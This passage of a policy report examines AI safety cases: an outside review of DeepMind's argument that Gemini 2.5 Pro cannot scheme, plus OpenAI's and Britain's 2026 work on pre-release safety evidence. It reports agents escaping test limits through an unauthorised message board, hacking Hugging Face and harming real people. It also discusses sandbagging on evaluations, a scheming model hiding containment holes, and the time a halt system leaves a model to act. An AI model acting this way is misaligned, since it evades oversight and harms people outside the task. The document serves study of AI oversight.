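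The paper also does not define severe harm. DeepMind had written elsewhere that society should decide which harms count as severe. The reviewers replied that, until society agrees, the developer has to state what its safety case covers. They supplied their own threshold of more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties from one incident. Their reply is consistent with Bloomfield's earlier view that tolerable risk is a political question, because a developer can say which harms it has considered without deciding how much risk the public should accept.

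The setting is just as unclear. DeepMind's safety case is for "internal deployment", which could mean use by its own researchers or by all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees, some of whom maintain software that billions of people rely on. The "model" could also mean the language model alone or the whole arrangement around it. The reviewers drew that arrangement with eleven parts, including the people who set tasks and review the results, the software that stores the model's memory, the tools it can use and the monitors that watch it. DeepMind's tests mainly examined one of the eleven, the language model itself. (The hazard analysis method STPA, which uses similar diagrams, had reached frontier AI by June 2025, when Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to an AI system working inside a company.)

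The other ten parts matter because they can supply what the model lacks. A model that couldn't work out its own situation might read about it in its instructions, or learn about it over many sessions if it has memory. The reviewers considered this a critical challenge to the thresholds in DeepMind's first step.

They also found the safety case's lifetime poorly defined. DeepMind expected it to cover immediate successors of the tested models for up to four months, but gave no measurable way to tell if it had expired sooner. Meanwhile, the company would be working to improve some of the abilities whose absence made the model safe. Planning and understanding what other people know are useful in a product, but they also help a model deceive.

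### Objections to the need for both abilities

According to the reviewers, either stealth or situational awareness might be enough for a model to cause severe harm. A stealthy model with no situational awareness could be given the facts it needs. A model with situational awareness but little stealth could persuade staff to relax their oversight, or do harm openly with the help of people who wanted the same result. The reviewers therefore wanted DeepMind to show that the model lacks both abilities, not just one. Some routes to severe harm require neither ability, for instance when an employee mistakenly gives a model far too much access.

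This makes a large difference to confidence. Suppose a reader is 80% confident that the model lacks stealth and 80% confident that it lacks awareness, and that the two doubts are independent. If either inability is enough for safety, the argument fails only when both doubts are justified:

1 − (0.2 × 0.2) = 96%

If safety requires both inabilities, confidence falls to 0.8 × 0.8, or 64%. This calculation assumes the doubts are independent, which they may not be. A model that deliberately did badly on one set of tests would probably do so on the other. If that were the only source of doubt, confidence would be 80% under both versions of the argument.

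DeepMind labelled its evidence for the awareness requirement "expert consensus". The reviewers read the cited work and thought it showed only that awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety. None of it established that "basic" awareness is the right threshold. One of the two main sources also describes failures that need no awareness.

The reviewers were equally unconvinced by the comparison with employees. DeepMind's diagram lists "threat modelling and examples" as support for the claim that people under ordinary oversight can't cause severe harm, but the reviewers found only a short paragraph of reasoning. They offered counterexamples in which nobody needed stealth to cause harm. One was the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which crashed 8.5 million computers. In another, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software in 2012, sent more than four million unintended orders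 to the stock market in 45 minutes, and lost over $460 million.

These examples are weaker than they look because both were accidents, whereas DeepMind was concerned with deliberate harm that overseers would try to stop. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half the reviewers' own threshold for severe harm. Still, a saboteur wouldn't need exceptional skill if the bad update looked like an honest mistake. A better example appears only in an appendix. In 2008 the French bank Société Générale discovered that a trader had hidden unauthorised bets, which cost it about €4.9 billion. The trader acted deliberately, the harm was severe by any definition, and he was fairly junior.

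DeepMind had acknowledged much of the problem with comparing AI to employees. It noted that a model can act faster than people, may have more opportunities to do harm, and might have superhuman skills in areas such as coding, leaving its overseers unable to follow its work. It also noted that companies may oversee AI less closely than they oversee staff, partly to save money. The reviewers added that many copies of one model could fail in the same way at the same time, and that DeepMind hadn't described the oversight in enough detail for anyone to judge it.

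On first reading, the reviewers also noticed that an argument about what the model can't do depended on people stopping the model. That makes it partly a control argument, like the cyber template's branch on novel attacks, which relied on monitoring. The reviewers later listed this among the points they would have developed with more time. It deserved more attention because a company that relaxed its oversight would invalidate the safety case even if the model didn't change.

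### Objections to the tests

DeepMind had already warned that its tests might be too hard or too specific to show what a model could do in practice, that it had compared the models with very few people, and that a model might have done badly on purpose (sandbagging) or for lack of help. The reviewers objected that DeepMind nevertheless relied on the results without trying to rule out sandbagging. This is hard to rule out because a model aware enough to recognise a test of awareness could choose to fail it. The reviewers ask for "proof" that this didn't happen, but no known method can provide it.

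The reviewers' most specific new finding is that the eleven awareness tests amount to about three distinct tests. Nine were variations on one pattern, in which the model had to realise that it couldn't complete a task without changing a setting. All eleven also measured what the model did, and a model might understand its situation but lack the persistence or skill to act on it.

The reviewers thought two of the five stealth tests gave DeepMind's claim meaningful support. They described two others as weak evidence against it in one appendix and as nearly neutral in another. In one of those two, models could sway people's decisions without detection between 35% and 56% of the time, although this test may measure persuasion more than stealth.

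Three further objections apply to the safety case as a whole. DeepMind attached evidence directly to claims, the same fault York found in the cyber template. It also offered no evidence about the company, such as how it controls changes to a model after testing or who can overrule commercial pressure, though aviation and nuclear regulators expect both. Finally, DeepMind called its own defeaters important but expected the safety case to hold in the near future, without estimating the remaining risk or explaining why anyone should accept it.

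### Whether the evidence also fits the opposite claim

Two reviewers judged how much better the test results fitted each claim than its opposite, as Assurance 2.0 recommends. The method comes from confirmation theory, a branch of the philosophy of science.

Suppose there are 200 models, 100 with basic situational awareness and 100 without it. Say 95 of the models without awareness fail DeepMind's tests. Perhaps 30 of the models with awareness also fail, because they gave up early, used the tools badly or hid what they could do. Of the 125 models that fail, 95 lack awareness, so failing the tests gives 76% confidence that a model lacks it.

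The same result gives much more support to the narrower claim that a model can't reliably do tasks like the ones in the tests. Perhaps only 5 in 100 models that can do them would fail. In that case, 95 of every 100 models that fail can't do the tasks, and confidence in the claim rises to 95%.

In symbols, where C is the claim and E the evidence:

odds of C after the test = odds of C before the test × P(E | C) / P(E | not C)

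The final fraction is about 3 in the first example and 19 in the second. The formula also shows why it matters that nine of the eleven tests share one pattern. If each failure is twice as likely when the model lacks awareness, eleven independent failures multiply the odds that it lacks awareness by 2¹¹, or 2,048, which would move a reader from 50% to above 99.9%. If the nine tests count as one, there are only three independent failures, which multiply the odds by 8 and move the reader to 89%.

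All these figures are invented. The reviewers gave no figures in their main text, because the inputs would have been highly subjective and the tests overlap. They instead used verbal categories, ranging from strong confirmation to disconfirmation.

| Claim in DeepMind's argument | Support from the evidence |
|---|---|
| The stealth tests reflect the stealth needed for real scheming | Moderate |
| The model does worse than humans on those tests | Moderate |
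| The model lacks top human-level stealth | Weak |
| A model that fails the awareness tests lacks basic awareness | Weak |
| The model fails the awareness tests | Moderate |
| The model lacks sufficient awareness | Weak |

In both branches, the evidence moderately supports a claim about the tests but only weakly supports the claim about deployment that the argument needs. The two reviewers who did this work said it forced them to examine the evidence from different angles, but that the output wasn't directly useful. They recommend it only if time permits.

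None of this shows that Gemini 2.5 Pro was dangerous, and the reviewers don't say it was. They describe the gaps as typical of the field.

### Who should review a safety case

DeepMind's rules give the decision to people inside the company. Google DeepMind (2025) announced that February that a "corporate governance body" would review the safety case before general release of a model that needed one. The 17 April version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google DeepMind, 2026) calls this body the "appropriate governance function" and extends its review to high-risk uses within the company. Google (2026) names an internal forum, Launch Review, that approves DeepMind's model releases. The company may consult outside experts "as needed", but they have no vote. A newsletter article, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes other changes in the April version but criticises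 its reliance on internal judgment "with limited external accountability".

Internal reviewers can see everything and can meet a release date, but they work for the company that wants to release the model. Barrett, Bloomfield and their co-authors think external reviewers are needed to try to prove that the system is unsafe, because the people who write a safety case have conflicting incentives and tend to look for evidence that they are right. They also recommend that the company, rather than individual researchers, sign the safety case, partly because people find it uncomfortable to criticise a colleague's work or have their own criticised.

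Anthropic has tried an arrangement between the two. In 2025 it published a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, along with an internal review and an independent one by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. For the next report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw the unredacted text and other private material.

In May 2026 METR reviewed another Anthropic report, which argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research and development was very low. METR agreed with this conclusion but said the report did not provide enough evidence for it. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey that METR considered too small and too coarse, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on that evidence alone, but METR's own tests of the model supported the conclusion. METR expected Anthropic to amend the public report.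 The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had no tests of their own, so they could judge only the argument.

Invited reviewers depend on the developer for access, and the developer can choose not to invite them back. An uninvited team can say what it likes, but it spends much of its time guessing. The reviewers of DeepMind's case had to invent a definition of severe harm, a model of the system and an analysis of the hazards. They say that with closer contact they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents before continuing.

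The reviewers recommend several rounds of challenge and reply. Timing is a serious obstacle, because a single round took three months and DeepMind expected its safety case to last about four. The published review appeared almost a year after the case, too late to affect any decision about Gemini 2.5 Pro. Six people working full time could do the same hours of work in about three weeks, a small expense for a company that trains frontier models. The reviewers leave to future work whether a faster review is possible and whether outsiders should join earlier in development.

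On access, they distinguish between what is necessary and what would be best. A developer should at least provide:

- the argument in a structured form, the exact version of the system, and the decision the safety case supports
- a description of the deployment and its oversight
- the full design of the tests, with samples of the records they produced
- a list of hazards and an estimate of the remaining risk
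- the conditions under which the safety case would expire

Ideally, trusted reviewers could also run tests themselves and watch the monitoring in operation. The developer could keep sensitive details from the public, but should say that they exist and what part they play in the argument. The review doesn't settle who would pay for this, or what should happen if a company ignored the result.

### DeepMind's response and AISI's part

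The paper doesn't record whether DeepMind commented on the draft, and no public reply is known, though one may exist. The reviewers had suggested a lower threshold than top human-level stealth, and DeepMind moved in that direction in its April framework, which now tracks whether a model has enough awareness and stealth to get round "basic oversight mechanisms". No evidence links the change to their suggestion, and DeepMind published the framework ten days before the date on the review.

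The same framework gives safety cases a narrower role than the reviewers wanted. DeepMind requires one only when a model reaches a "critical" capability level. A model that reaches the new level for stealth and awareness gets periodic risk assessments instead. If a model is below every level, DeepMind considers it acceptable because it should lack the dangerous abilities. That is an inability argument, but DeepMind's rules don't require anyone to write it out as Phuong and her co-authors did.

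Nobody from AISI appears among the authors, contributors or people thanked in the review, although the reviewers hoped AI safety institutes would read it. AISI did have some contact with the model. In Fortune's *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of breach of trust over delayed Gemini* (2025), a DeepMind spokesperson said AISI was among the outside testers of Gemini 2.5. That December, Google DeepMind described a partnership with AISI. AISI therefore had access that the reviewers lacked, but there is no sign that it used this access to examine the safety case.

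*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* also appears in the 2026 listings of ICML, one of the main machine-learning conferences. Arcadia Impact advertised another volunteer project with Bloomfield for summer 2026, on how safety reviews could help people reach a shared understanding of frontier AI. Elizabeth Dearden-Williams, an AISI employee, was the expert on a different project in the same programme, about risk scenarios for government.

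## Britain's 2026 work on technical practice and safety evidence before release

The York researchers argued in March 2026 that a safety case should begin long before release. Two incidents that summer gave a practical reason to agree, because both happened during testing.

In July, several OpenAI agents got round the limits of a test by communicating through an unauthorised message board, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Dame Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to the AI minister about it on 4 September. In her letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), she asked whether the government thought companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient or was considering legal requirements.

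The other incident happened during one of AISI's own tests of hacking ability, when AI agents went beyond their task and took sustained action against real people. AISI reported this in August and paused its highest-risk hacking tests. The AI Security Institute's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains that AISI had given the agents internet access so that they would have the same tools as an attacker. Before resuming, AISI tightened its controls on that access, began monitoring tests as they ran, and reconsidered how it designed them, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. By 1 October AISI was able to restart most of its testing.

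These precautions can weaken the evidence for a safety case. AISI's cyber template uses the tests a system fails as evidence of what it can't do. An agent without the internet can't look up a newly published weakness or download a tool, so it may fail a test that it would pass if a criminal ran it with internet access. Testers can compensate by building a realistic imitation of the internet, but then they have to argue that the imitation is good enough.

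### AISI's October statement

On 22 September the Prime Minister committed Britain to working towards principles and standards for developing the most capable AI systems securely and with appropriate transparency. The AI Security Institute described its part in this on 12 October in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026). It aims to identify the technical practices and controls that frontier AI most urgently needs, and plans to work with developers and others to establish best practice, which could later inform formal technical standards.

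AISI said that AI progress had "outpaced several practices used to manage risk", and that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. This is close to York's through-life argument. Nothing shows that York's paper influenced the statement, and the summer's incidents are enough to explain the new emphasis.

The institute said it was drawing on three years of testing and research with industry and "other technical authorities". It gave the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, apparently the latest name of the US institute, as an example. AISI had also been working on shared guidance with its counterparts abroad. In July, an international network with ten members, including France, Japan, Kenya and the European Union, completed its first best practice document, according to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions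 in AI measurement* (2026). That guidance covers how to evaluate AI systems, whereas the October statement also covers how companies develop them.

Adelard had told the nuclear regulator that nobody has settled what good practice is for AI. If AISI and the developers settle it, a nuclear operator will have something to measure a supplier against, but will still need independent checks on the finished product. A developer could follow every agreed practice and still produce a model that is unsafe for a particular use, so a list of practices can't replace a safety case.

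AISI stated that it was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". A technical reason for caution is that a rule written in 2026 could oblige companies to keep using a method that no longer works in 2027. Goal-based rules would avoid this, but AISI has no power to make anything compulsory.

### OpenAI's safety cases for training

*Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published on 28 September 2026, went further than AISI in one respect by proposing a condition for continuing to train a model. OpenAI had stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September, after a research model gained limited internet access, and it resumed on 1 October.

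OpenAI said developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Ideally the documents would be safety cases, which OpenAI described as "comprehensive, structured, evidence-based arguments about risk" used in other safety-critical industries. It called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that matching the rigor of those in aviation or nuclear power would be hard, because new complexity emerges at each level of AI capability.

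OpenAI's first guidelines cover technical safeguards, operational practices and the investigation of misalignment incidents. Investigating these incidents resembles a defence contractor's duty to follow up data that might refute a safety case.

OpenAI's short definition leaves out the defence standard's "given application" and "given environment". Both are much easier to specify for a training run than for a public release, because the company owns or rents the computers, employs the people with access to them and chooses the tasks. The company can therefore carry out the first of Bloomfield and Rushby's eight steps, describing the environment. It can also make a basic list of hazards: the model might reach outside systems, interfere with the monitoring, or sabotage the research it is helping with.

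Training changes the model, so a safety case can become outdated. Suppose a company writes one on Monday, based on tests showing that the model can't get out of its sandbox, the sealed-off computer environment it runs in, but by Friday the model may be able to get out. The company would have to argue that the model's abilities could not improve that much before the next test, or that the sandbox would hold even if they did. Engineers starting up a new reactor have a milder version of this problem, and they raise the power in stages, checking the results before each increase. Training in stages might also work if the company kept the stages short and the tests were good at showing what the model could do.

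By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases into its own process. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, dated 18 November, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. A model has to pass one review before staff use it and another before release. During research the company relies on containment. For internal use it tests the model's alignment and monitors its behaviour closely, and for external use it adds protection against large-scale misuse.

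This covers more of a model's life than most of the safety cases the York researchers criticised. OpenAI also describes its approach as defence in depth, which Bloomfield and Rushby had wanted. OpenAI says its stricter requirements are slowing its releases.

Two of the safeguards suit the arguments engineers prefer. One is that frontier training now runs with no live internet access. A model with no network connection to the outside can't attack a website, however capable it is, so a safety case can rely on the network's design instead of a guess about the model's abilities. The company would have to show that no such connection exists, which the September incident suggests is harder than it sounds.

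OpenAI also has a central system that can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. This is a guard in Bloomfield and Rushby's sense, because it can be simple even if the model is not. But someone first has to notice the problem and give the order. If monitoring took ten minutes to raise an alarm and an employee took five more to act on it, the model would have 935 seconds in all, and the system's 35 seconds would be about 4% of the total. A safety case that relied on the halt system would need evidence about the other 96%. (AISI's cyber template had the same weakness on a scale of days.)

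A third safeguard, OpenAI's continual use of its strongest models to test the containment, is harder to assess. These models may well find holes that people would miss, but they may also share blind spots with the model being contained, and a scheming model could conceal a hole it found. The safety case would be stronger if people or very different software also looked for holes.

### Who checks OpenAI's argument

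In 2024 Buhl and colleagues described independent review as typical for a safety case. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 kept the decision inside the company. A Safety Advisory Group recommended safeguards, the company's leaders could approve or reject its advice, and a board committee oversaw them. OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would rewrite its safety rules, so these arrangements may have changed.

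OpenAI has since named four organisations that will independently evaluate its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published two days before its account of safety cases. They are Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce, the last two known for studying how models work internally. All four come from AI research rather than aircraft or reactor assurance.

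The protocol addresses several problems that the volunteers who reviewed Google DeepMind's safety case encountered or left open. Assessors work on site in a secure environment and can talk to employees. The protocol also sets out procedures for settling disputes and publishing results, and rules on conflicts of interest, including cooling-off periods. An assessor with this access could find out whether staff actually follow a shutdown procedure, which an outsider can't learn from a published paper.

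Evaluating safeguards and reviewing a safety case are different jobs. An assessor might confirm that monitoring catches 95% of test attacks without asking whether 95% is enough or whether the attacks resemble real ones. Assurance researchers could contribute most on those questions.

In May 2026, OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also listed ISO 42001 among the standards that inform its approach to risk. ISO 42001 describes how an organisation should manage its work on AI, for example by assigning responsibilities and keeping records. Following it would provide useful evidence about OpenAI as a company, but would not show that any one model was safe. The reviewers of DeepMind's safety case had found that it lacked evidence about DeepMind itself.

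### The Commons committee's ten gaps

Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee opened an inquiry on 13 October, the day after AISI published its statement. It produced its first report, HC 689, on 18 November. The committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identifies ten gaps in Britain's arrangements for AI safety and makes recommendations on each.

Four of the gaps correspond closely to what Britain's offshore oil industry gained after Piper Alpha. This comparison, which isn't in the committee's summary, helps show how the gaps are connected.

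| Gap identified by the committee | Nearest equivalent for a North Sea platform |
|---|---|
| No definition of acceptable harms and risk thresholds | The law requires risks to be as low as reasonably practicable |
| No independent verification of safety claims | A regulator reviews the operator's safety case |
| No safety evidence required before release | A new installation can't start work until the regulator accepts its case |
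| No power to restrict or halt deployment | Inspectors can order dangerous work to stop |

The parts depend on one another. Reviewers can't judge the evidence without a definition of acceptable risk, and a regulator that rejects the evidence can only give advice unless it can also stop the release.

The committee said that decisions about which risks society should accept "must ultimately rest with Government, accountable to Parliament". Bloomfield and Rushby took much the same position in 2024. If the government adopted this position, a developer's top claim would have to refer to a risk limit that the developer hadn't chosen.

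Verification matters most when a public body and a company disagree about safety. The committee pointed out that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee any action in that case. For example, if AISI thought a model could help an amateur attack a water company and the developer disagreed, the developer could still release it.

The summary describes the gap in pre-release evidence as an absence of "safety-proof evidence". Taken literally, this means proof that a model is safe, which is more than any safety case provides. The summary also doesn't specify what form the evidence should take, though the form makes a large difference. A company could provide test scores, a risk report of the kind Ryan Greenblatt prefers, or a full safety case, but only a full safety case requires it to explain why the results make the model safe enough for its intended use.

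Another gap concerns internal use, training and containment, so the committee, like AISI and OpenAI, was examining risks that arise before release. The committee also wanted stronger safeguards for irreversible releases, such as models the public can download. Bloomfield and Rushby had raised the same concern about recall.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee thought no single approach would be enough and suggested combining targeted laws, a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse, and an international convention. The duty is the closest of these to existing safety law, but developers could not meet an unqualified duty to prevent harm for a product with a billion users. A qualification like the one in ALARP would avoid this problem and give developers a reason to write something very like a safety case.

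A second parliamentary committee considered what a model's developer owes the companies that build on it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, found that developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to the organisations that use their systems. The committee wanted responsibility for preventing harm to rest with whoever is best able to prevent it. For a medical assistant that sometimes recommends the wrong dose, that could be the model's developer, the company that built the assistant, or both. Deciding who is liable would give the developer and its customer a reason to agree on what evidence the developer should provide, though it wouldn't settle what that evidence should be.

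### Who gave evidence

The inquiry's opening session had three panels, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic spoke first about the safety concerns that led them to leave. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind then responded, partly by describing how they work with AISI. Senior AISI officials appeared last.

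This was a sensible way to test the companies' account, but none of the panels represented safety engineering. Someone who had reviewed reactor safety cases could have told the MPs what a regulator does with a weak one. Assurance researchers may have contributed through the committee's written evidence or the other hearings it drew on.

The committee uses "assurance" in a different sense. It hopes Britain will become a leading exporter of "AI assurance", meaning services such as testing and evaluating AI systems. Similarly, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) gives the Centre for the Governance of AI, Apollo Research and the company Faculty AI as examples of the organisations that have grown up around AISI. A minister could therefore fund "AI assurance" generously without any of the money reaching York, Adelard or others who have written safety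 cases for reactors.

### Whether AISI can be independent without powers

In a May 2024 report, during AISI's first year, a committee of MPs expressed concern at suggestions that some developers had not let the institute test their models before release, according to a summary carried by Wired-Gov.

In September 2026, Politico reported that the White House had asked frontier AI companies to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. AISI regained access after 17 days. Cavanaugh and Camilleri concluded that the institute could no longer take early access for granted. In October, Taylor (2026) asked in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether AISI was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

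Critics can point to two weaknesses in the present arrangement. A tester can't assess a model it never sees, and one that depends on goodwill has a reason to be lenient. That incentive isn't evidence that AISI has softened a finding, but it affects how much an outsider can learn from AISI's silence.

Suppose an institute tests 200 models, 100 of them sound and 100 seriously flawed. If it has nothing to lose, it publicly criticises 90 of the flawed models and, by mistake, 5 of the sound ones. Of the 105 models it doesn't criticise, 95 are sound, so an uncriticised model has about a 90% chance of being sound. If fear of losing access led the institute to criticise only 60 of the flawed models, 135 would go uncriticised and that chance would fall to about 70%, even if the tests were just as good.

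Public funding doesn't make the AI Security Institute (AISI) fully independent of the companies whose models it tests. They don't pay it for this role, but any of them can end the relationship by not sending its next model. By contrast, the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) can be strict even with the companies that pay for its research, because it can refuse them a licence.

There is a good case for what AISI does now. Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in pre-release tests, attracting technical specialists into government despite lower pay, and producing testing software that other institutes use. If a developer fixes a weakness because AISI reported it privately, the public is safer, even though nobody forced the developer to act. A company may also show more to a partner than to an inspector who could use the information to block a product.

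The AI Security Institute had earlier argued that state bodies can use national security expertise that private testers lack. That expertise would help address the cyber template's defeater about secret attack methods, which even a very well-funded private assessor would have trouble addressing.

New powers might also achieve less than their supporters hope. The Commons committee acknowledged that firms based in the United States and China, outside Britain's jurisdiction, develop most of the leading models. Parliament could make AISI's tests a condition of selling a model in Britain. But a US government request caused September's interruption. If the US government ordered a company not to share a model with AISI and Britain required it to, the company might delay its British release, and AISI would still not see the model early. A legal power would be more useful against a company that was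 merely reluctant or disagreed with AISI's findings.

Not all the companies oppose compulsion. OpenAI has called for mandatory national safety requirements in the United States, based on what a model can do, and has supported California bills on independent safety assessment and standards for AI auditors. In the meantime, it wants frontier developers to write voluntary standards. Companies that help write the standards will strongly influence any later law, so it matters who else takes part.

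Cavanaugh and Camilleri propose that AISI help set the requirements for testing AI in critical national infrastructure, and that the UK Accreditation Service certify the firms that meet them. Separating the two roles would make AISI's access to unreleased models less important, and the requirements could draw on the expertise of people who already assure power stations and railways. They accept that widening AISI's remit in this way would need a political decision.

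They also advise AISI not to become a research funder, to avoid overstretching its technical staff. Grants are one of the few ways assurance researchers could work with the institute without joining it. If AISI took this advice, these researchers would have to rely on other public bodies for funding, as they mostly do already. One of those bodies is ARIA, which paid for York's study of self-driving cars. In the September letter, Onwurah asked how the government would protect ARIA's independence after its chair, Matt Clifford, accepted a senior role at Anthropic.
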